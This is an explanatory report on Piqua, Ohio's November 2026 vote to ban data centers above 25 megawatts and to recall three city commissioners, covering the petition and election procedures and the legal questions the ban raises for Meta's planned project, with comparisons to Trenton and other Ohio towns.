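This case looks relevant to Piqua, where the commission had passed the data center's tax ordinance as an emergency measure. The charter requires at least 75 percent of commissioners, or four of the five, to approve such a measure. The measure passed 4–0 with one member absent, so a single opposing vote would have defeated it. The charter also requires a preamble that defines the emergency, and the Ashville decision might have helped residents argue that a vague preamble was not enough.

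But it did not affect the November vote. The commission passed the tax ordinance nine months before the petitions for the ban and recalls became a major public issue, and there is no publicly known referendum petition against it. A charter amendment is also a different procedure, which residents can use whether or not an earlier ordinance was passed as an emergency.

Piqua's charter prohibits the commission from using emergency legislation to grant a franchise. Residents who wanted a referendum on the AES Ohio agreement, approved in August 2026, therefore did not need the Ashville ruling to overcome an emergency designation.

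### How the recall petitions worked

According to the recall provisions published online for the City of Piqua, one voter from a commissioner's ward can start a recall by filing a sworn statement with the city clerk. The statement must name the commissioner and allege grounds such as inefficiency, neglect of duty, misconduct, incapacity or incompetence.

Disagreement over a data center is not on the list, but the charter requires only an allegation and does not require the clerk to decide whether it is true. A resident could describe approval of an unpopular project as neglect of duty and leave voters to judge. The allegations against Piqua's three commissioners are not readily available.

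The clerk then issues numbered batches of petition papers and records who received them. Organizers have 30 days after the sworn statement is filed to return signatures from 1,250 registered voters for each commissioner, or about 42 a day. The signers can live anywhere in Piqua, although the first voter must live in the ward. The same resident could presumably sign all three petitions, so the campaign did not necessarily need 3,750 different supporters.

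The number is high for a city of Piqua's size, at about 27 percent of the 4,668 votes in the 2023 contest. An amendment petition needs only 10 percent of the votes cast, so the recall petitions were stronger evidence of organized support than a petition for the ban alone would have been.

The City of Piqua requires a committee of five to ten registered voters to circulate and file each petition. Everyone who collects signatures must swear before a notary that they saw people sign. Signers must use ink or indelible pencil, and a signature without an address does not count.

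The city clerk has ten business days to examine the petition and sends the papers to the board of elections, which checks the signatures. If there are too few, organizers get another ten business days to add more. If they still fall short, they can begin a new petition.

All three recall petitions had passed these checks by 26 September, when Mercer County Outlook published the city's election notice, so each must have had at least 1,250 valid signatures. The notice does not give the totals or the date officials certified each petition.

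Piqua residents tried and failed to recall four commissioners in 2010, according to *Ohio* (2011), a post on a blog about recalls. The city then proposed raising the number of signatures required for a recall from 1,000 to 2,000. Voters changed the section on signatures in November 2011 and again in 2023, and it now requires 1,250. A requirement of 2,000 would have made the 2026 campaign considerably harder.

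The 2011 proposals would also have protected new commissioners from recall for their first six months in office, up from three. The longer period, if it became law, would matter most for William Walker, who joined the commission after the votes of 3 November 2025. If he took office in January 2026, the six months would have ended in July, so an August petition could have met either limit.

### Two elections on the same day

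Piqua's next regular city election was due in November 2027, so the recalls needed a special election. The Miami County Board of Elections chose 3 November 2026, when polling places would already be open for the general election. The vote on Piqua's charter amendment was also legally a special election, under the same constitutional rule that applied in Trenton.

The county had to run the recall as a separate election with its own ballot. Residents who wanted to replace the three commissioners had until 5 October to file as candidates, and a ten-day protest period followed. The city said in its notice that the recall ballots would therefore not be ready when absentee voting began for the general election.

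It is unclear which ballot carried the ban. The city's notice lists only the recalls and the candidates to succeed the commissioners as part of the special election, but WHIO reported after the vote that voters had also decided the charter amendment in the special election. The distinction matters for turnout because voters had to check in at a second table to get the special ballot. If the ban was on that ballot, people who skipped the second table did not vote on it.

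The extra step was simple but easy to miss. Mobley warned about it eight days before the election, and Laura Bruns, director of the county board of elections, told WHIO that voters "will have to check in separately at both elections". The procedure depended on how a person voted:

- People voting by mail had to file a separate application for the special election by 8:30 p.m. on 27 October.
- Early voters in Troy, the county seat, checked in for the general election in a hallway and for the special election inside the elections office.
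- On election day, voters at Piqua's three polling locations checked in for one election and cast that ballot before checking in for the other. Each election had its own counting equipment.

Voters could take part in both elections or only one. By 28 October, 15,289 people across Miami County had voted, according to WHIO. Anyone from Piqua who voted before the special ballots were ready had to come back or apply for a second ballot to vote in the recall.

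This arrangement probably reduced the number of recall votes. It may also have affected who cast them, since people with strong opinions are more likely to stand in a second line. Many of those people wanted the commissioners removed, but the commissioners' supporters also had a reason to make the effort. Without turnout figures, there is no way to tell which side lost more votes.

### The results

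Voters approved the ban and removed all three commissioners. Ali described both outcomes as overwhelming. The county's vote totals are not readily available, so this report omits the votes for and against the ban, the turnout and the margin in each recall.

| Commissioner | Ward | Vote on the November 2025 agreements | Result of the recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| James D. Vetter | 1 | In favor | Removed |
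| William Frederick Walker Jr. | 3 | Not yet on the commission | Removed |
| Frank DeBrosse | 5 | In favor | Removed |

Voters answered a separate question about each commissioner, so they could have removed some and kept others. They removed Walker, who had no vote on the agreements of November 2025, which suggests that many voters were judging more than those votes. They may have objected to how Walker handled the AES Ohio agreement, or they may have wanted a new majority. No exit poll on their reasons is publicly known.

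Mayor Kris Lee and Commissioner Thomas Hohman had also voted for the project's November 2025 agreements, but neither faced a recall on this ballot.

The first results were unofficial. Election staff had to finish the initial count of the general election before counting the special one, which helps explain why news of the recall came around midnight. The board of elections then checks the returns and certifies a final result. Piqua's certification date is not readily available, but a correction at that stage would be unlikely to reverse an overwhelming vote.

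### Filling the three seats

The same special ballot let voters choose successors in case the recalls passed. Candidates had to live in the ward they wanted to represent and collect between 50 and 100 signatures there. Voters citywide chose among the candidates for all three seats, and the charter awards each seat to the candidate with the most votes.

Choosing successors at once kept the commission from being left with too few members to act. It needs three members present to do business and three votes to pass an ordinance or resolution. If the city had removed three commissioners without a way to replace them, the remaining two could not have passed a budget or changed the city's position on the data center. The charter lets the Planning Commission take over temporarily only if the city loses all five commissioners.

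The names of the winning candidates and the date they take office are not readily available. It is unclear whether every ward had a candidate. In 2011 the city proposed letting the Planning Commission fill a recalled member's seat if nobody ran, but it is not clear whether voters adopted that change.

WHIO reported that Piqua will hold another election in February 2027 and linked it to the continuing dispute over the data center. It is unclear what residents will vote on. It could be a referendum on the AES Ohio agreement, since Lange had said she would try to overturn it, but this is unconfirmed.

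### How Piqua compared with other towns

Piqua's vote was one of many local votes on data centers. In mid-September, *Data Centers Are on the November Ballot in These 18 Ohio Communities* (Sivaram, 2026) counted 18 communities with data center measures. By election day, Ohio had more of these measures than any other state, according to Costello and Nissley.

Voters sided with data center opponents in all 21 contests in the final tally, which the VW Independent's headline gave as "0-for-21". The larger total may include measures that reached the ballot after September, or it may count more than one measure in some communities.

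The wins came in towns with different disputes. Trenton, where a much larger data center was already under construction, approved its 25-megawatt limit by 80 percent to 20, Knobel reported. Urbana approved a ban after its council paused a project. *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (Martinez-Smiley, 2026) also describes signs of the backlash in Wilmington, where Amazon had chosen a site. Voters in Grove City, near Columbus, and Conneaut, on Lake Erie, supported restrictions too.

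Measures usually reach the ballot where opponents are organized, often because a company has proposed a data center nearby. Towns that welcome data centers, or have never considered one, are less likely to hold such a vote, so the measures' perfect record does not show that every Ohio town would vote the same way.

Gallup's national poll of May 2026, in which about 70 percent opposed data centers in their own areas, avoids some of that problem because it also includes people in places without a local dispute. Piqua's ban was therefore typical of public opinion, not a sign that the city was unusually hostile to technology. The comparison is approximate, since people can dislike a project without supporting a ban, and others may accept small data centers but oppose ones above 25 megawatts. Without the city's vote totals, the comparison also cannot show whether Piqua was more or less opposed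 than average.

The recall was a less common step, partly because residents can recall officials only where local law allows it. Sidney, just north of Piqua, had no recall procedure, so residents submitted 561 signatures for a charter amendment to create one. The city rejected their petition. On 3 September, the state supreme court ordered Sidney to send the petition to the county board of elections, according to Court News Ohio's *Sidney Must Submit City Recall Election Proposal to Board of Elections* (2026). By then, Piqua residents had submitted recall petitions against three commissioners under a procedure that had been in their charter for decades.

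## What the ban can do to Meta's project

The ban stops anyone from starting a new data center above 25 megawatts in Piqua. It may not stop Meta, whose company J5 LLC had signed agreements with the city before the vote. Ten days after the election, AIStockWire's *Eight Ohio Towns Voted to Ban Data Centers Above 25 Megawatts* (2026), a post on a stock-news blog, called the ban's effect on Meta's project unclear. No court is known to have ruled on the question.

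### Events since the election

Piqua's commission canceled two meetings after the recall, WHIO reported on 8 November 2026 in *Neighbors react after city commission cancels 2 meetings after special election recall*. One person in the story said it "would be problematic to have recalled commissioners still conducting city business". The cancellations meant the commission could not respond formally to the ban at those meetings.

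Meta is not publicly known to have commented on the result, withdrawn an application or sued Piqua. The plans of the two remaining commissioners, the three incoming ones and Save Piqua are not publicly known either. AIStockWire counted Piqua among eight Ohio communities that adopted a 25-megawatt limit, all with at least 60 percent of the vote in unofficial results.

The last known step toward construction was the filing of tree-clearing plans with the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency earlier in 2026. As of April, regulators could still review the project's wastewater limits and the air permits for its backup generators. No building permit or construction work at the site is publicly known.

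Meta's August statement in This Local Life made its $1 billion investment conditional on the project, so Meta would probably not owe that money if the project ends. The $8 million for emergency services could also be lost.

### Whether Meta already has a right to build

A court would start with the amendment's words. If the amendment exempts approved projects, the dispute is over. If it prohibits "construction", as the similar statewide proposal does, it would seem to cover any building Meta has not yet started. Courts usually presume that a new law governs only future conduct, but pouring a foundation after the vote is future conduct, even if the city approved the project earlier.

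Meta's main defense would be a vested right, meaning a right to build that a later change in zoning cannot take away. Two decisions of the Supreme Court of Ohio set much of the framework:

- In *Gibson v. City of Oberlin* (1960), the court held that a city could not apply a new zoning ordinance retroactively to deny a building permit that the owner was entitled to under the rules in force at the time of the application.
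- In *Smith v. Juillerat* (1954), a case about planned strip mining, the court held that spending money on preliminary work did not create a right to a use that the owner had not substantially begun.

Data centers were a permitted use on Piqua's heavy industrial land before the vote. Under *Gibson*, J5 therefore has a serious claim if it filed a complete application that met the city's standards before the amendment took effect, even if the city had not yet issued the permit. J5 had time to file, since Save Piqua had submitted its petition by August. It is not publicly known whether J5 applied or when the amendment took effect.

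Without an application, Meta would have to rely on the city's approvals and its own spending. It could argue that it bought or secured land, signed two agreements and committed up to $75 million for public works because the city had already allowed data centers there. A court might find it unfair to change the rules after that. But *Smith* is a major obstacle, because clearing trees and designing water mains look more like preparation than operating a data center.

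The city's encouragement may not help Meta much either. Zoning is a governmental function, and in *Hortman v. Miamisburg* (2006), the Supreme Court of Ohio held that people cannot use promissory estoppel, which enforces a promise someone reasonably relied on, against a city carrying out such a function.

Residents could also note that, in its August announcement, the city treated the project as not yet approved. A company with a settled right to build would not normally need further approval. Meta could answer that the missing approval was the AES Ohio agreement, which the commission approved soon afterward. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

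Even a successful claim might protect only the first phase of the project, and the ban could still limit later growth. The city presented two buildings, while the PJM grid filing suggests a much larger campus. A permit for two buildings would not normally give Meta a right to add a third years later.

### The lawsuit in Trenton

Trenton offers the closest legal comparison. Its voters adopted a 25-megawatt limit on the same day, when Prologis was already building a data center there well above that limit. Prologis sued the city on 12 November, according to *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026). The project covers nearly a million square feet and reportedly has links to Amazon Web Services.

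Prologis called the amendment unconstitutional and said the city could not apply it to a "vested, permitted and substantially constructed project". The company argued that Ohio law protects developers who receive valid permits and spend substantial sums relying on them. Trenton changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centers in the industrial district, and Prologis says the city then approved its construction plans.

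Lawyers for Trenton taxpayers argued that the ban could apply to the project, according to Nissley (2026), in *Developer sues Trenton over voter-approved data center ban*. Their best argument would be that the amendment restricts construction, which includes finishing the campus. A court could also treat buildings that are well underway differently from those that are only planned. AIStockWire counted four buildings in the project and found that local outlets disagreed about whether the ban applied to them.

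Prologis appears to have a much stronger claim to a vested right than Meta. It says it has permits and a largely built project, whereas Meta has signed agreements and no publicly known construction. If Prologis lost on that claim, Meta would have little reason for optimism. But a Prologis win based on its permits and completed work would not establish that agreements alone create a vested right.

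The case is in federal court, so a trial judge's decision would not bind Ohio courts on Ohio property law. The judge could ask the Supreme Court of Ohio to answer a question of state law. That court has already ordered a public vote on Trenton's ban, as Court News Ohio reported in *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*, but it did not decide whether the city could apply the ban to Prologis.

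### Whether the ban breaks Meta's contracts

Meta could also argue that the ban unlawfully impairs its contracts with Piqua. Article I, Section 10 of the US Constitution prohibits states from passing laws that impair "the obligation of contracts", and the rule covers local laws too. Article II, Section 28 of the Ohio constitution also prohibits laws that impair contracts, as well as retroactive laws, but it names only the General Assembly, the state legislature. The federal clause is therefore the more direct basis for a claim against a city charter.

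Neither rule makes every contract immune from new laws. Under the two-step test the US Supreme Court described in *Sveen v. Melin* (2018), a judge first asks whether the law substantially impairs the contract, considering how far it undermines the bargain and interferes with the parties' reasonable expectations. If it does, the judge asks whether the law is an appropriate and reasonable way to advance a significant and legitimate public purpose.

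At the first step, Meta could argue that the ban defeats the purpose of both signed agreements, because a promise of water for a large data center is worth little if nobody may build it. Residents could answer that the ban leaves the city's promises in place. Piqua could still lay pipes and honor the tax terms, but J5 could not use them as it had planned.

The wording of the agreements could decide this point, but their terms on changes in law, termination and damages are not readily available. If J5 agreed to obey all city laws as they change, it accepted some of the risk of a ban. If Piqua promised to apply only the zoning in force at signing, J5 would have a much better claim, though residents could still argue that a commission cannot use a contract to give up the voters' power to change the law.

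*Stone v. Mississippi* (1880) supports that argument. The US Supreme Court let Mississippi outlaw lotteries even though the state had earlier granted a company the right to run one, because a legislature cannot bargain away its power to protect public health and morals. Meta could reply with *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977), in which the Court was more skeptical of a state that had changed its own financial obligations. The two cases support different outcomes for Piqua because its agreements combine financial promises with a use of land that the city normally regulates.

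In *Horwitz-Matthews v. City of Chicago* (1996), a federal appeals court held that a city does not unconstitutionally impair a contract merely by breaking it, as long as the other party can still sue for damages. That court does not cover Ohio, but under its reasoning the ban could stand and Piqua could owe J5 damages.

The amount of money at stake can't be estimated without the agreements and a record of J5's spending. The escrow account for public works could hold up to $75 million, or about $3,700 for each Piqua resident, but the city may have spent little of it. J5 has made no publicly known claim for damages.

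The risk was smaller in Ashville, the village where residents sought a referendum on a data center agreement. The agreement was a summary of proposed terms, and Court News Ohio reported that only four of its provisions were binding. One required the developer, EdgeConneX, to pay the village $50,000 to $100,000 to hire professional advisers. Piqua had gone much further by signing full agreements before its residents voted.

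Meta could also claim that the ban takes its property without compensation, but this claim looks weaker. Courts generally allow zoning that reduces the value of land if the owner still has other worthwhile uses for it. The Piqua site could still be used for a warehouse, a factory, or a data center of 25 megawatts or less.

### Who would defend the ban

A company's lawsuit against a city can leave officials defending a ban they opposed. Trenton's council had tried to keep the limit off the ballot before Prologis sued the city. Residents asked to join the case on 19 November, arguing that the city and Prologis "share a common goal" (Nissley, 2026, *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer's challenge*). They had reason to worry about a weak defense or a settlement that would let construction continue. No ruling on their request is publicly known.

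The same problem is less likely in Piqua because voters recalled and replaced a majority of the commission. The new members may be more willing to defend the ban than the people who approved the project, although their views are not publicly known. The two remaining members, Mayor Kris Lee and Commissioner Thomas Hohman, could not set the city's legal strategy on their own.

Residents may be able to go to court if the city does not enforce the ban. Ohio law lets a taxpayer ask a city's lawyer to sue over certain violations of law and, if the lawyer refuses, bring the case on the city's behalf. A neighboring property owner who would suffer special damage from a zoning violation can also seek an injunction. State law already provides both procedures, so the charter would not need to create a new right to sue.

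Wilmington residents proposed zoning rules for data centers that would have let private citizens sue over violations. On 18 September, a majority of the Supreme Court of Ohio held that the county board of elections could keep the measure off the ballot because of that provision, according to Court News Ohio's *Proposed Data Center Regulations for Wilmington Will Not Be on November Ballot* (2026). The court did not hold that a city lacks the power to limit the size of data centers. If Piqua's amendment contains a similar provision, its opponents could challenge it.

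### The city's power and the state's

Piqua's authority to adopt the ban comes from home rule, which Ohio added to its constitution in 1912. Article XVIII, Section 3 lets municipalities govern themselves and adopt local police regulations that do not conflict with state "general laws." Police regulations protect public health, safety and welfare, and they include zoning. Section 7 lets a city adopt its own charter, and Section 9 lets voters amend it.

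The US Supreme Court has sided with Ohio municipalities in two zoning cases. In *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), it upheld the power of a Cleveland suburb to keep industry out of residential areas. In *City of Eastlake v. Forest City Enterprises* (1976), it upheld a charter rule that required voters to approve changes in land use, but added that an owner could still challenge the result of a vote as arbitrary. Judges usually give lawmakers wide freedom to choose a threshold, and large power users plausibly create more heat, noise and demand for infrastructure than small ones, so a developer might struggle to show that the 25-megawatt limit is arbitrary.

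Meta could also argue that Piqua's voters reversed one administrative decision rather than making a general rule. In *Buckeye Community Hope Foundation v. Cuyahoga Falls* (1998), the Supreme Court of Ohio ruled that approving a site plan under existing zoning was administrative, so voters could not overturn it. But Piqua's amendment covers every large data center in the city, which makes it look like ordinary legislation. Meta's argument would be stronger if someone tried to use the amendment only to cancel existing approvals.

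State lawmakers could override the ban with a conflicting general law, even though it is in the charter. But a short statute forbidding cities to ban data centers might fail. In *Canton v. State* (2002), the Supreme Court of Ohio struck down a law that stopped cities from excluding certain manufactured homes. The court required a general law to meet four conditions:

- It must be part of a comprehensive statewide body of legislation.
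- It must apply uniformly across the state.
- It must set police regulations itself, and not merely limit a city's power to set them.
- It must impose a rule of conduct on people generally.

A statewide permit system for data centers would have a better chance. In *State ex rel. Morrison v. Beck Energy Corp.* (2015), the same court stopped the city of Munroe Falls from enforcing its own drilling permit rules against a company that already had a state permit. The city's rules conflicted with Ohio's detailed system for regulating oil and gas wells. The court limited its decision to those rules, so it did not settle how far a city could restrict drilling through ordinary zoning.

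Ohio already reviews large power plants in a similar way. The Ohio Power Siting Board approves them, and cities generally cannot require a second approval. Court News Ohio reported that EdgeConneX planned to seek the board's approval for its gas plant in Ashville. But a data center is not itself a power plant, so the board's current powers do not appear to override Piqua's limit.

It is unclear whether any pending Ohio bill would override local limits. None of the subjects that State Senator Brian Chavez's data center bill reportedly covers would by itself cancel a city's size limit. A new bill could follow in 2027, since companies now have a practical reason to ask for one.

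Opponents of data centers are trying to change state law in the other direction. Conserve Ohio, the group behind the statewide 25-megawatt proposal, says it has collected 130,000 signatures toward a vote on 2 November 2027, AIStockWire reported. Nobody has verified that count. If voters approved the proposal, state lawmakers could not repeal it with an ordinary statute. Developers could still challenge it under the US Constitution, including its Contracts Clause.

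### Building outside the city

Meta could avoid the ban by moving the project to a nearby township, but it would still need water and sewer service. The new commission could be reluctant to extend the city's pipes to a data center that its voters had refused to allow.

Taking the current site out of Piqua would be harder. Ohio courts can detach unplatted farmland (land not formally divided into lots) from a city that annexed it, but the procedure is mainly for owners who pay more in city taxes than they receive in benefits. A company planning a data center on land Piqua zoned for heavy industry would be an unlikely candidate. The owner would probably also lose the city's property-tax exemption, and the parties would have to rework the water agreement.

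Amazon's plans near Trenton show how quickly the township option can change. In August, trustees in Madison and St. Clair townships rejected Trenton's attempt to annex land for an Amazon data center, according to WYSU's *Madison, St. Clair townships reject Trenton's effort to annex land* (2026). Madison Township owned 243 acres of that land. Jeff Willoughby, president of the Madison trustees, said the annexation would create islands of township land that were hard to serve.

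Those votes kept the site out of Trenton, so Trenton's ban did not cover it. AIStockWire reported that the plan included 18 buildings. But on 7 December, St. Clair Township's trustees also voted to ban data centers, which may stop the Amazon project (Barrier, 2026, *St. Clair Township trustees vote to ban data centers*). A developer who leaves a city because of opposition can easily face just as much from a township board.

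Local restrictions are not always effective. WYSU reported in February that Jerome Township, near Columbus, approved data center permits after adopting a moratorium, and that Lordstown, in northeast Ohio, ended up in a legal battle after blocking a project. Those disputes involved different local rules, so they are weak evidence of how a judge would treat a charter amendment.

### The plan to overturn the AES Ohio agreement

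Alisha Lange's plan to overturn the AES Ohio agreement gave Save Piqua another way to challenge the project. It is not publicly known whether she filed a referendum petition or how many signatures she collected.

Article XVIII, Section 5 of the Ohio constitution delays certain city utility ordinances for 30 days, during which voters can petition for a referendum. The section may not cover a franchise for AES Ohio, and Piqua's charter has its own referendum rules. If a 30-day limit applied, it would have expired in September.

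The February 2027 vote that WHIO reported could be the result of Lange's effort, but this is still unconfirmed.

Overturning the agreement could hurt Meta even if the company had a vested right to build, because without AES Ohio the buildings might not have enough power. Meta could look for another supplier or generate electricity on site, but either would take time and money. A referendum would also face the question left open in Ashville of whether the agreement was legislative or administrative.

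### What happened in northwest Ohio

Developers sometimes drop a project before a court rules on the ban. WBNOWQCT's *Voters approve charter amendments last week that restrict data centers* (2026) reported that the Ohio cities of Oregon, Defiance and Upper Sandusky had adopted size limits, and that local officials credited the votes with ending a significant proposed project. The station did not name the project, but Vantage Data Centers had just dropped a plan in Oregon, which is near Toledo.

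Oregon's limit passed with 60.7 percent, the narrowest result among the eight 25-megawatt measures, and Vantage's original plan ended within two days of the vote. Vantage said that "the referendum outcome means this opportunity will not move forward as proposed", according to a 13abc report quoted by AIStockWire. That statement does not rule out a smaller project or a different site.

| City | Company | Project when people voted | Known response |
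|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Vantage | Proposed | Dropped the plan by 5 November |
| Trenton | Prologis | Permitted and partly built | Sued on 12 November |
| Piqua | Meta | Agreements signed, no known construction | None publicly known |

Meta's project in Piqua had gone further than Vantage's, which was only a proposal, so Meta has more to lose. But Meta appears to have built much less than Prologis, which gives it a weaker claim to a protected right. Meta also has many other places to build, and a lawsuit could take longer than finding a new site. If Meta leaves, Piqua may never learn whether its ban could have stopped a project the city had already approved.
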